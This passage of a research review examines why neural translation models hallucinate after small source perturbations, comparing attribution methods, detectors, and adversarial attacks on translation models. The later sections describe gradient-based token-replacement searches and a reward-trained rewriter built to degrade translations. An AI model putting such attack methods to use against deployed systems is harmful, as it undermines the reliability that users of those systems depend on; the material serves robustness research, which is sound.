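According to relevance propagation, both kinds of hallucination drew on fewer source tokens and were much more static. If the scores are normally distributed and the standard deviation is the spread within each group, a difference of 2.16 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen fluent hallucination would be more static than a randomly chosen good translation about 94 percent of the time. For a difference of 3.16, the figure would be about 99 percent.

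The result for fluent outputs is more informative than the higher figure for repetitive ones, because a model that keeps writing the same phrase is likely to keep using the same source tokens. In the notice about website comments, the contributions of the source tokens stayed roughly the same at almost every step, even though the words kept changing. In the good translation of the same sentence about Republicans, the contributions shifted as the translation progressed.

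Attention weights give the opposite result for fluent hallucinations, which appear less static than good translations and appear to use more source tokens. Anyone relying on attention alone would have rejected both hypotheses for these outputs, which are the most likely to deceive a reader.

The evidence that the model concentrates on a few source tokens is weaker than the evidence for staticity. The differences are smaller, and Xu and colleagues chose the threshold for the high-contribution ratio that produced the largest difference. Their measure of staticity required no such threshold.

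### Why the start of the sentence matters

The source contribution was unusually high at the beginning of the sentence in the hallucinations, whereas it was higher toward the end in the good translations. Xu and colleagues suggest that this higher contribution toward the end may help determine when the translation ends.

The beginning of the source sentence seems to become important during hallucination even when the perturbation is somewhere else. The researchers saw this pattern after they introduced misspellings and changed capitals at random positions, so it can't always be explained by an extra token at the front attracting most of the contribution.

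It is unclear why the first source tokens contribute so much during hallucinations. Memorization may play a role, since the sentences came from the training data, and Raunak and Menezes found that the opening of a memorized sentence can trigger its translation. But if the model were only responding to a memorized opening, the good translations should depend on the beginning too, and on average they depended more on the end. Another possibility is that the decoder normally starts near the beginning of the source and moves on as it translates, but stays there when it hallucinates. This would produce both the high contribution of the first tokens and the static distribution, though the study does not test it.

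### Why other experiments found that the model ignores the source

Voita and colleagues found that the source sentence contributed much less to the next token when they gave the decoder the beginning of an unrelated translation instead of the correct human one. They used an English–French Transformer trained on 1 million sentence pairs and tested it on 1,000 pairs of equal length. They supplied the beginning of a random French sentence from the same test set and measured the contributions to the most probable next token. A single random token was enough to cause a large drop in source contribution.

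Xu and colleagues call these cases pseudo-hallucinations because the experimenters, not the model, supplied the unrelated words. The experiment shows what happens when the decoder has to continue text that does not fit the source. It cannot show how a model comes to generate such text, or whether it would use the source the same way if it had generated the words itself.

Voita and colleagues used the random beginnings to test the link with exposure bias. They compared standard training with minimum risk training, which lets the model learn from its own outputs. They also tried word dropout, replacing 10 percent of the tokens with random ones during training. The model with minimum risk training had the highest source contribution when it continued random sentences. Word dropout also increased the source contribution when applied to the translations, but reduced it when applied to the source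 sentences. A decoder trained to continue imperfect text therefore relies more on the source. This supports the idea that exposure bias makes models rely too much on the translation so far, but it does not show that this reliance causes hallucinations after a change to the source.

Ferrando and colleagues came closer to real hallucinations, because they inserted only an unknown-word symbol into the partial translation and let the model write the rest. They conclude that the model "largely ignores source tokens during hallucinations". Their German–English model was trained on European Parliament proceedings, but their quantitative analysis used sentences from recorded talks, so the material was also less familiar than the training sentences that Xu and colleagues perturbed.

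Their attribution method, called ALTI+, works differently from relevance propagation. In each layer, it measures how close each incoming vector is to the vector that the layer produces, and assigns larger contributions to closer vectors. It then multiplies and adds these contributions along all the paths through the network. If every decoder layer takes a share s directly from the encoder and the rest from the translation so far, the total source contribution after L layers is

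1 − (1 − s)ᴸ

With six layers, a share of 30 percent per layer gives a total of about 88 percent, and a share of 5 percent gives about 26 percent. A modest change in every layer can therefore change the total considerably.

ALTI+ also measures contributions to the decoder's final vector, before the model turns it into probabilities for particular tokens, whereas relevance propagation starts from one token's score and measures contributions to the choice of that token. Their results also differ for the end-of-sentence token. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, this token made almost no direct contribution in cross-attention by their measure, while relevance propagation assigned it about 11 percent of the source contribution in Xu's data. Part of this gap may arise because the token can also influence the vectors of other source tokens inside the encoder.

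Still, the attribution method is probably not the main reason for the conflicting results:

| Study | What the experimenters changed | Attribution method | Total source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Replaced the partial translation with a random one | Relevance propagation | Much lower |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Inserted an unknown symbol into the partial translation | ALTI+ | Much lower |
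| Xu and colleagues | Changed the source sentence | Relevance propagation | About 0.1 higher |

Voita's and Xu's groups used the same method and got opposite results, while Ferrando's group used a different method and got results similar to Voita's. The difference between the low totals and the high one comes from where the change was made. Damaging the partial translation leaves the source intact but gives the decoder text that the source did not lead it to write. The decoder can continue that text fluently only by relying on the words already there.

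When the source is changed instead, the decoder begins without any wrong words, and its first token depends entirely on the encoder's representation of the altered sentence. If that representation favors an unrelated phrase, the source itself supports the hallucination. Each later word then follows from text that already agrees with this misreading, so there may be less conflict between the source and the translation so far than when an experimenter supplies the words. This is consistent with Voita and colleagues' finding that, in normal translation, the source contributed more when the model continued its own translation than when it continued a human one. They suggest that the model's own translations are easier because they contain fewer rare words and simpler syntax.

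The experiments differed in training data as well as in the location of the change. Xu's English–Chinese model had 18 times as much training data as the English–French model in Voita and colleagues' random-sentence experiment. Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more data generally rely more on the source, so a large drop in source contribution could be less likely in Xu's model. But this does not obviously explain why that model's hallucinations had a higher source contribution than its good translations. A direct test would apply both attribution methods to one model, once after a change to the source and once after a change to the partial translation.

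A low total source contribution is not a reliable sign of hallucination on its own. With a multilingual model, Ferrando and colleagues found much lower average source contributions for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish, but this does not mean that most of the Zulu and Xhosa translations were hallucinations. They suggest that the model may be more likely to stop following the source when it translates into a language with little training data, but say that this needs further research.

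### What it means for the use of the source to be brittle

When a small change to the source sentence causes a hallucination, source tokens still influence every prediction, but the model no longer moves through the sentence. The results from Voita's and Ferrando's groups fit a different failure, in which the decoder stops using the source and continues its own text.

A good translation needs different information from the source at different steps. The sentence about Republicans must first lead to words about a party and an election, then to delegates and a convention, and finally to the value of a vote. If the same source tokens contribute in the same proportions at every step, the source can still push the output toward a general topic or type of text, but it does little to help the decoder decide what to translate next. The translation so far would then determine most of the changes from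 one word to the next.

A more cautious version of the exposure bias explanation is still possible. After a wrong start, the decoder may still use the source, but the source no longer makes the right continuation more likely than a fluent but unrelated one. The source's total contribution can be high even then, because relevance propagation measures how much the source influenced the chosen token, not how well it separates that token from better alternatives.

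The problem may start in the encoder. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* found that hallucinations on ordinary text often accompany a deficient encoder, especially its embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model), and vulnerable cross-attention. If the same is true after a perturbation, the decoder could be using the source as much as before but receiving misleading information from it.

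The static pattern could also be a result of the hallucination instead of a cause. Once the model is writing about website comments, no part of a sentence about an election corresponds to the next word, so nothing would make the contributions shift. Voita and colleagues' experiment with random sentences provides a partial check, because it creates the same mismatch without changing the source. There, the contributions at each step were spread over many source tokens, and the spread stayed roughly constant. In Xu's hallucinations, a few tokens near the beginning dominated. A mismatch between output and source therefore does not seem to produce the whole pattern, although the models and measures were too different for a firm conclusion.

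Researchers could find out whether the altered source helps cause the static contributions by giving the model the original source sentence and making it produce the same hallucinated translation, word for word. If the contributions were just as static, the unrelated output would be enough to explain them. If they shifted, the altered source would have to be part of the cause.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable before-and-after analysis of perturbed sentences for a large language model. Most of these models have no separate encoder and process the instructions, source and translation as one sequence, so there is no cross-attention to examine. Relevance propagation could still estimate how much each of the three contributes to a prediction, but a drop in the source's contribution might mean either that the model was following its instructions more closely or that it was relying more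 on its own translation.

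## Do induced hallucinations resemble those that occur on ordinary text?

Induced and natural hallucinations look alike inside the model in at least one respect. The source contributions stay nearly static in both, so a detector trained only on induced cases could find most of the hallucinations in a set of unaltered sentences. There is less reason to think the two kinds have the same causes, and the evidence conflicts on how much the source contributes in total.

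### The objection to artificial settings

Hallucinations on clean text are so rare that most researchers provoke them by perturbing the source sentence, adding bad sentence pairs to the training data, or giving the model text from an unfamiliar subject area. In a 2022 study, Guerreiro and colleagues objected that these procedures amplify the problem and obscure how models behave in standard conditions. They also doubted that detection methods developed with them would work on ordinary text.

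*Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* excludes perturbed sentences for a similar reason, arguing that they push the model into extreme cases and make the causes harder to understand. However, its own test material was also unusual, because the researchers gave a news translation model text from other fields. Their detection rule flagged 6 percent of the legal sentences and 43 percent of the information technology sentences.

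Guerreiro and colleagues studied hallucinations under conditions closer to normal use. They trained a German–English model on two-thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and used it to translate the rest, which came to about 1.3 million pairs after they filtered out noisy ones. They then used ten detection methods to select 3,415 translations for professional translators to judge. The translators found 294 hallucinations and judged 60 percent of the translations correct.

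Several detection methods from artificial settings failed on ordinary text. A rule from work on unfamiliar text, which treats a translation as a hallucination if its chrF score is below 1 percent, flagged only 2 of the 1.3 million translations. When most of a model's cross-attention fell on the end-of-sentence token, the translation was almost always correct, although this pattern was commonly believed to mean that the model was probably hallucinating.

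Xu and colleagues found that attention to the end-of-sentence token was no better as a sign of hallucination on perturbed sentences, so its failure on ordinary text does not show that induced hallucinations are different. They point out that the belief that this attention pattern signals hallucination rested on attention maps of individual examples. That belief may have been wrong for both kinds of hallucination.

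A related measure, the number of source words that receive hardly any attention over the whole translation, did work on the clean data. Among the methods that need no human translation, only the model's confidence did better. By contrast, in the fluent cases that Xu and colleagues induced, more source tokens received high attention than in good translations. This could be a real difference between natural and induced hallucinations, but the two studies also used different models and calculated attention differently.

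### Training on induced cases, testing on natural ones

In the most direct test of the resemblance, Xu and colleagues built a small classifier with nine inputs and fewer than 400 parameters. The inputs were staticity at several segment lengths and the normalized contributions of the first and last few source tokens, all calculated by relevance propagation. For each language pair, they trained the classifier on about 1,000 translations, roughly half of which were hallucinations caused by perturbations. The training data included no natural hallucinations.

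The researchers then tested it on unaltered sentences from European Union legislation for German–English and from transcripts of talks for English–Chinese. Bilingual annotators judged 189 of 423 German–English translations and 111 of 408 English–Chinese translations to be detached hallucinations.

The following table gives the area under the curve for each detector. This is the probability, in percent, that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen translation of another kind, so guessing would give 50.

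| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with all nine inputs | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| Without staticity | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| Without the contributions of the first and last tokens | 92.7 | 96.1 |
| Same kinds of input, calculated from attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| XLM-R, trained on synthetic errors | 45.6 | 93.3 |

Removing staticity lowered the classifier's result by 15 to 17 points, but removing the other inputs made almost no difference. The static pattern therefore has the strongest evidence of being a symptom that induced and natural hallucinations share. Induced hallucinations also depend heavily on the beginning of the source sentence. Natural ones may too, since the classifier still did much better than guessing when given only the contributions of the first and last tokens, but these contributions added little when it was also given staticity.

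The last row shows that other artificial examples can transfer badly. Xu and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on about 300,000 synthetic examples to detect hallucinations. They made the hallucinations in this set by methods such as pairing source sentences with random translations. This detector nearly matched the small classifier on the talks but did worse than guessing on the legislation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the shift in subject matter, which was larger from news to law than from news to talks. The small classifier was probably less affected by this shift because its inputs describe how the translation model uses the source, not what the text is about.

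The classifier detected more than repetition. Many of the natural hallucinations were repetitive, and repetitive outputs tend to have static contributions. But a simple count of repeated word sequences caught only 59 percent of the hallucinations in German–English and 71 percent in English–Chinese, while the classifier caught 76 and 86 percent. Even if the classifier caught every hallucination that the count caught, it must also have caught at least 42 percent of the others in German–English and 50 percent in English–Chinese. The resemblance therefore extends to some of the less repetitive outputs, which are more likely to mislead a reader.

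### Limits of the transfer test

Xu and colleagues chose most of the test translations because they had low automatic scores, so hallucinations made up 45 percent of the German–English set and 27 percent of the English–Chinese set. In ordinary use, where hallucinations are rarer, even a small false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The English–Chinese classifier wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the translations that were not hallucinations. If it had the same error rates on 10,000 translations containing 10 hallucinations, it would find 8 or 9 of them but also raise more than 450 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of its warnings would be correct. The real figure should be higher, because the test set contained unusually many poor translations, which are easier to mistake for hallucinations.

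The test sentences were unaltered, but they came from subject areas that the models had not been trained for, which is one of the settings Guerreiro and colleagues objected to. The main test therefore shows that the symptoms transfer from perturbed sentences to unfamiliar text, but it does not show that they transfer to the text a model was built for.

In a smaller test closer to normal conditions, Xu and colleagues translated 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese and examined the 20 translations that each detector ranked as most suspicious. For both the small classifier and XLM-R, 9 of the 20 (45 percent) were hallucinations. That precision is low for practical use, but if hallucinations occur in 0.2 to 2 percent of translations, it is at least 22 times what random selection would achieve. Training on induced hallucinations evidently helped the classifier detect hallucinations on familiar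 text. Nobody checked all 10,000 translations, so it is unknown how many hallucinations the classifier missed.

Combining detectors reduced false alarms. The researchers adjusted the small classifier and XLM-R so that each flagged 1 percent of the sentences, then kept only those that both flagged. Of the 12 translations left, 10 were hallucinations, a precision of 83 percent.

The classifier's mistakes suggest that some natural hallucinations lack the shared symptoms. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the German source describes goods shipped to the Community in the same condition in which they were sent to an exhibition. The model wrote "that the would be considered in the community, in which you will be exclusive". Annotators labelled this a detached hallucination, but the classifier did not flag it. Xu and colleagues say the classifier can miss cases in which the model mistranslates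 a long stretch of rare or unseen words rather than processing the source abnormally. Such cases are probably rare or absent among induced hallucinations, because the model must have translated the unperturbed sentence well.

### Total source contribution

Induced and natural hallucinations may also differ in how much the source contributes in total. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) measured this with ALTI+ in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, using the clean German–English translations collected by Guerreiro and colleagues. They averaged the source contribution over all the tokens of a translation and treated a low average as a sign of hallucination. The area under the curve was 84.9 for all hallucinations and 98.7 for fully detached ones, which have no relation to the source. Low source contribution was thus a clear sign of full detachment in natural hallucinations,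 whereas Xu and colleagues found a slightly higher contribution in induced hallucinations than in good translations.

Part of the conflict could come from differences in the attribution methods or in the types of output studied. Among hallucinations that kept some connection with the source, Dale and colleagues found one group with scores like those of fully detached outputs and another with scores like those of ordinary errors. Xu and colleagues separated repetitive outputs from fluent ones but did not divide outputs by degree of detachment.

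The transfer test can't resolve the conflict. None of the classifier's inputs measures the total, so the classifier could succeed even if the total rises in induced hallucinations and falls in natural ones.

Low source contribution may occur in both natural and induced hallucinations, but the evidence is limited. In their 2023 study of multilingual models, Guerreiro and colleagues found that detectors for natural hallucinations would catch more than 85 percent of induced ones. One detector looked for unusually low source contribution, again measured with ALTI+, and the other for repeated sequences of four words. If the first caught many of the cases, induced hallucinations can have low source contribution too. But the study gives only a combined figure, and the dedicated translation models often produced repetitive output after a perturbation, so the second detector may have caught most of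 them.

### Whether they have the same causes

Shared symptoms do not prove that induced hallucinations and those on ordinary text have the same cause. Static contributions may result from any output unrelated to the source, so several different failures could produce them. A classifier that relies on static contributions would detect all of these failures without telling them apart.

Raunak and colleagues proposed that memorized training sentences cause induced hallucinations and that mismatched training pairs cause natural ones. To test the second idea, they added about 21,000 mismatched pairs to a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs from talks and trained new models. In one version, they paired each of 21 target sentences with 1,000 different, unrelated source sentences. The resulting German–English model hallucinated on 9 of 21 source sentences that were not in its training data, and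 8 of its outputs were exact copies of translations in that data. In another version, they paired each of 21 source sentences with 1,000 unrelated translations, and the model produced oscillatory hallucinations for 16 of these sentences. None of the 21 sentences had been perturbed, and a model trained without the added pairs did not hallucinate on any of them. The experiment shows that mismatched pairs can cause natural hallucinations, so the causes of the two kinds may differ. It does not show how often mismatched pairs are responsible in practice, since the models were small, the test had only 21 sentences, and the effect of the repeated translations was much weaker from English into German (2 hallucinations instead of 9).

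In the clean data of Guerreiro and colleagues, only 4 of the 44 different fully detached hallucinations were copies of a training translation, which suggests that exact copying is uncommon. However, the researchers also found that the hallucinations contained long passages that occurred often in the training data. This is consistent with the model falling back on familiar phrases, as it also seems to do after perturbations.

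*Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* points to a possible difference at the start of the encoder. The researchers tested how well they could predict the words of the human translation from each layer of the model. Using only the embeddings, they predicted 39.0 percent of the words for all the sentences from talks, but 28.6 percent for those on which the model hallucinated. The gap was hardly larger at the end of the encoder, so most of the problem seemed to be present already in the embeddings. Poor embeddings can't fully explain a hallucination induced by inserting a word, because embeddings don't depend on context. Adding "or" to a sentence doesn't change the embeddings of the other words, which were good enough for a correct translation before.

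This comparison has a weakness, because the study selected its hallucinations by their low overlap with the human translation and then measured how well the embeddings predicted that same translation. If the human translation was very free or belonged to another sentence, both scores would be low even if the embeddings were fine.

Some hallucinations on ordinary text may have the same triggers as induced ones, since ordinary text also contains typos and unusual capitals. A typo can affect the model in the same way whether a writer made it by accident or an experimenter inserted it. Both examples of natural hallucinations that Xu and colleagues give come from German sentences written entirely in capitals.

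Many natural hallucinations are as fragile as induced ones. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low model confidence and had the model translate each source sentence ten more times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They used an automatic quality score to choose the best translation of each sentence. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 percent, and the number of hallucinations fell to about a third. The model could therefore translate most of these sentences, just as it can translate a sentence before a perturbation. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to correct, and Guerreiro and colleagues attribute this to a closer connection between these hallucinations and the training data.

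## How does the effect relate to adversarial attacks on translation models?

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model fail, even though the correct answer has barely changed. By this definition, most hallucinations under perturbation are adversarial examples, but most known attacks on translation models don't cause hallucinations. They only lower the quality of a translation or put a chosen word into it. Research on attacks also tends to look for the most damaging change to a sentence, whereas the hallucination studies mostly inserted tokens or typos without regard to how the model would react.

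### What counts as an adversarial example for translation

The idea of adversarial attacks comes from image recognition. An attacker can change an image's pixel values so slightly that people see no difference but the model labels the image differently. Text allows no changes that small, since a reader can usually notice even one altered letter. There is also no standard measure of the distance between two sentences. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, therefore define adversarial examples by meaning. The change should preserve the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of the translation.

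Their formula uses two similarity scores between 0 and 1. The first, s_src(x, x̂), compares the original source sentence x with the altered one, x̂. The second, s_tgt, compares a translation with the human translation y. If the model translates x as y_M and x̂ as ŷ_M, the damage to the translation is

d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M)] / s_tgt(y, y_M)

or 0 if the second translation is at least as good as the first. The attack succeeds if

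s_src(x, x̂) + d_tgt > 1

This is the same as requiring d_tgt > 1 − s_src, so the translation must lose a larger share of its similarity than the source does.

In one example, a recurrent model translated the French sentence "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès" as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases." After a search misspelled three of the French words, the model produced only "de plus." The source similarity was 0.81 and the damage 0.84, for a sum of 1.65, so the attack succeeded. The human translation is "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits", which shares no pair of consecutive words with the model's first translation. The first translation's adjusted BLEU without smoothing is therefore 0, and the two-threshold test for hallucinations would have excluded the sentence before any perturbation. Michel and colleagues measure relative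 loss and set no minimum quality for the first translation, so their adversarial examples can start from a poor translation that the hallucination test would rule out.

The formula is only as reliable as the similarity scores it uses. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning, then compared the ratings with three automatic scores. chrF matched the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.59 for French source sentences and 0.50 for English translations, while BLEU reached 0.42 and 0.36. But chrF can still miss errors. In another of their examples, misspelling two words in "C'était en Juillet 1969" changed the translation from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The month disappeared, but the measured damage was 0, probably because the human translation also begins with "This is".

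### Does an inserted token preserve the meaning?

An inserted token usually changes the meaning of a sentence at least slightly. If "or" is added before a sentence, a careful translator would probably translate the "or" too. A random noun at the front makes the sentence ungrammatical, and a translator might keep it or treat it as a mistake. Michel and colleagues used a rating scale from 0 to 5, where 4 means essentially equal meaning with some unnatural expressions and 3 means the same key information with different details. Most sentences with one inserted token would probably get a 3 or a 4.

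Such a small change can count as a successful attack because the formula weighs it against the damage to the translation. Suppose the first translation has a similarity of 0.60 to the human one and the hallucination has a similarity of 0.15. The damage is then 0.75, and the insertion counts as a successful attack if the similarity between the two source sentences is above 0.25. Adding one word to a 20-word sentence leaves the similarity far above that. Even when Michel and colleagues used a search that could replace three words with any others, the average source similarity stayed at about 0.69 or higher.

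A high score for similar spelling does not guarantee similar meaning. Adding "never" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while leaving most of the letters the same. Michel and colleagues give the example of replacing "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly", which a careless evaluation would count as an attack. If the translation then changes moderately, the model may have translated the new sentence correctly.

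This objection is weaker for detached hallucinations, because the exact meaning of the source matters less when the translation has little to do with it. If someone added "never" to the sentence about Republicans and the model produced the notice about website comments, the output would be wrong for both versions of the source. Very short texts are an exception, because deleting one word from a two-word heading can remove half of its content.

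### Random changes and optimized ones

A random test estimates what share of the allowed changes make the model fail, where an allowed change might be inserting any token from a fixed list at the front of a sentence. An optimized search looks for the allowed change that does the most damage. The two methods can give very different results. If 1 insertion in 10,000 ruins a sentence, 30 random insertions have only about a 0.3 percent chance of including it, but an effective search may find it quickly. The random test is more useful for estimating how often accidental errors will cause trouble, and the search is more useful for finding out how bad the worst allowed change can be.

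Several of the hallucination experiments fall between arbitrary perturbation and adversarial attack. The 2018 experiments allowed so many insertions per sentence that they came close to a simple search. Shi and colleagues tested every one-character deletion, which let them measure both the failure rate and the worst case for that kind of change.

In an early study of noisy text, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) found that both natural and synthetic noise break neural machine translation. Natural noise consists of mistakes people make when they write, and synthetic noise consists of errors a program introduces. According to Michel and colleagues, this study and other early work on attacks focused on the damage to the translation and did not examine whether the source had kept its meaning.

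Search-based attacks often use gradients. During training, the gradient shows how a small change to each of the model's weights would alter its error. An attacker who has access to the model can instead calculate how a small change to each word's vector would alter it. If wᵢ is the vector of the word at position i and ŵ that of a possible replacement, the estimated effect of the replacement on the error L is

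(ŵ − wᵢ) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to wᵢ. With a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 40,000 words, one calculation of the gradients is enough to estimate the effects of 800,000 replacements. The estimate treats the error as a straight-line function of the vector, so it becomes less reliable when the new word's vector is far from the old one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues (2018) used gradients to choose single-token replacements in HotFlip, and also attacked character-level translation models. Some of their attacks only made the translation worse. Others tried to make a chosen word appear in it, which was also an aim of Seq2Sick, an attack on word-based models that Cheng and colleagues published the same year. Sadrizadeh and colleagues (2023) instead used a kind of method that relaxes the choice of tokens into a continuous problem and works in the space of word vectors, as Kalikman,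 Sukup and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*.

Later work also built on the requirement to preserve meaning. Michel's thesis chapter in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes one follow-up that used the proposed similarity measures as rewards for a program that learns to generate attacks. Another follow-up substituted characters with different encodings to make the altered text hard to distinguish from the original.

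Michel and colleagues compared three gradient-based searches, each of which replaced three words or word pieces per sentence. The first allowed any replacement. The second allowed only the ten tokens with the closest vectors to the original's, which often have related meanings. The third swapped neighboring letters inside a word, or repeated the word's last letter if no swap was possible. The table gives averages, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a German–English Transformer that used word pieces. On this scale, a successful attack needs a sum above 100.

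| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 71.5 | 25.1 | 96.6 |
| Ten nearest tokens | 75.9 | 18.6 | 94.5 |
| Swapped letters | 87.1 | 18.4 | 105.5 |

The unrestricted search did the most damage to the translation, but only by damaging the source even more. In one case it turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?", replacing "why" with "building". Swapping letters was the only method with an average success above 100 in all the models and languages tested.

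The search with nearby tokens also damaged Transformers more than recurrent models. With whole-word vocabularies, the average damage was 18.6 to 20.7 for the Transformers and 15.0 to 15.6 for the recurrent models. But in the 2018 insertion experiments, the Transformer hallucinated much less often than the recurrent model. Model sizes, training data and measures differed between the experiments, so the results don't establish which architecture is safer. They suggest that a model's resistance to one kind of change is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

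### What attacks do to the translation

Average damage of 18 to 25 percent after three optimized replacements means that most of the overlap with the human translation survived. Some translations may have collapsed completely, but the averages cannot show how many. Counting inserted keywords doesn't show this either, since a keyword can appear in an otherwise adequate translation or in one unrelated to the source.

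Michel and colleagues had raters compare 900 translations of altered sentences with human translations. A rating of 0 meant that the meaning was completely different or that one of the sentences was meaningless, and a 1 meant that only the topic was the same. These ratings could have shown how many of the translations were hallucinations, but the paper reports only how well the ratings agreed with automatic scores, not how many translations received a 0.

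There is also a technical reason why such attacks may miss hallucinations. The search by Michel and colleagues tries to increase

L = Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x̂, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability of the correct token yₜ when the decoder has all the earlier correct tokens. Suppose that every correct token of a 20-token translation has a probability of 0.9. A change that lowers all of these probabilities to 0.8 raises L by about 13.9, although greedy search would still produce the same translation. If another change lowers only the first probability, from 0.9 to 0.1, L rises by just 2.2. Yet this second change makes the decoder start with the wrong token, and if exposure bias keeps it from recovering, the rest of the translation may be lost.

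The formula therefore favors changes that slightly weaken the whole translation over changes that ruin its start. The decoder also never continues from its own mistakes under this formula. A search for hallucinations would need a different target, such as the loss of overlap between the model's complete translations before and after the change. That target is harder to optimize because choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful gradient, but a gradient-free search could still use it.

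### Training on perturbed sentences

The simplest defense is to include altered sentences in the training data. In the 2018 experiments, this reduced hallucinations mainly for the kinds of tokens and positions used in training. Agarwal and colleagues also tried dropout and several penalties on large weights, but according to *Hallucination*, none of these left as few hallucinations as data augmentation did.

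Adversarial training works similarly, except that a search generates the altered sentences while the model learns. In the version Michel and colleagues tested, the loss for each training pair is

(1 − α) × loss(x, y) + α × loss(x̂, y)

With α = 0.5, the original and altered sentences have equal weight, and with α = 1 the model learns only from the altered ones. The results below are for a German–English recurrent model with a vocabulary of whole words. The last column shows the damage from an attack that swaps letters, so lower is better.

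| Sentences used in training | chrF on ordinary text | Damage from swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 49.3 | 24.9 |
| Altered only, any replacement | 46.2 | 26.2 |
| Altered only, swapped letters | 48.9 | 17.2 |
| Both, any replacement | 48.6 | 27.3 |
| Both, swapped letters | 49.1 | 20.2 |

Training on swapped letters reduced the damage from swapped letters by up to a third and hardly affected ordinary translation. After training on unrestricted replacements, swapped letters did slightly more damage than they did to the original model, in all three languages and with both values of α. Michel and colleagues do not report whether this training protected the model against unrestricted replacements.

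The difference arises partly because each kind of perturbation needs a different correction. After an insertion at the front, the model should give the extra token little influence on the rest of the translation. After a typo, it has to recover the word's meaning from unusual subword pieces, or from the context if the word has become an unknown symbol. Training a model to ignore "or" at the start of a sentence does not help it work out what "Repulicans" means.

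The training pairs can also teach the model wrong translations. If a search has replaced "why" with "building", the human translation y is no longer correct for x̂, but training still rewards the model for producing it. Michel and colleagues think that such pairs explain why translation quality on ordinary input drops after training on unrestricted replacements alone. Insertions could cause the same problem. If the perturbed copy of a sentence begins with "or" but keeps the old translation, the model learns to leave the word out, even though many sentences correctly begin with "or".

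Another drawback of augmentation, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, is that its users must understand the different types of hallucination before they can choose the right perturbations. For example, a model trained on inputs with extra words may still hallucinate when the capitalization is unusual.

Training data without such perturbations can sometimes protect a model against them. *CipherDAug* (2022) describes a method that adds enciphered copies of source sentences to the training data. The cipher changes how the tokenizer splits each word, and the enciphered sentences contain fewer rare word pieces. In a test that used the 50 most common word pieces as perturbations, the number of German–English test sentences that led to a hallucination fell by 40 percent. The paper says the method works partly because it reduces the impact of rare words. This fits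 the possibility that a common token can disrupt a translation because the sentence contains rare words elsewhere. But a general improvement in translation could also reduce hallucinations, and the test covered only one kind of perturbation.

### Difficult source texts generated in 2026

Two papers from 2026 use adversarial methods to generate source texts that are harder to translate, because current models score so high on standard tests that the tests no longer distinguish them well.

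Kalikman and colleagues start with a real English text, usually of 10 to 20 words, and replace tokens to raise its estimated difficulty. Their estimator, Sentinel, predicts the quality of a translation from the source text alone. The search keeps 50 versions of the text, uses gradients to choose promising replacements, scores the results and continues with the best. One variant uses only whole words and typically replaces one to three of them. The other can use word pieces in its first phase, and its second phase makes the text more predictable to a language model, which usually makes it more fluent.

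The second variant can change the meaning completely. It turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The new sentence is not an adversarial example as Michel and colleagues define it. The experiment is still a valid test of difficulty because the researchers judge each translation against the new source text, using xCOMET, a learned quality score from 0 to 1 that needs no human translation.

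They tested 200 texts on three models: NLLB-200-3.3B, a dedicated multilingual translation model; TranslateGemma-27b; and Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model. The table shows averages over these models and five target languages. The last two rows are calculated from the detailed results in the paper's appendix.

| Source texts | xCOMET |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 |
| Paraphrased by a model | 0.88 |
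| Two words replaced by a prompted language model | 0.86 |
| Search with whole words | 0.86 |
| Two-phase search | 0.82 |
| Two words replaced at random by rare words | 0.78 |
| Two words replaced at random by common words | 0.75 |

The two-phase search lowered the xCOMET score for every model, by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.09 for TranslateGemma, but replacing two words at random lowered it further. The search would not necessarily find the worst case, because it optimized Sentinel's estimate instead of any translation model's errors and had to keep the text fluent. Random replacements don't have to be fluent and often produce nonsense. Some of the resulting drop in xCOMET may therefore come from the difficulty of judging a translation of nonsense.

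The human ratings raise the same concern. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two-phase search lowered the grammaticality of the English texts from 4.0 to 2.4. The quality of NLLB's translations fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. The evaluation covered 25 texts and did not include the random replacements.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to rewrite English texts. For each text it generates several versions, and two small translation models, a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB and a Helsinki model, translate them into Italian. A version earns a higher reward the more it lowers the estimated quality of the translations. It also earns rewards for correct grammar, similar length and similar meaning. The training method compares each reward rᵢ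 with the others for the same text:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If four versions earn 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, their values of A are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training then makes versions like the first more likely and versions like the last less likely.

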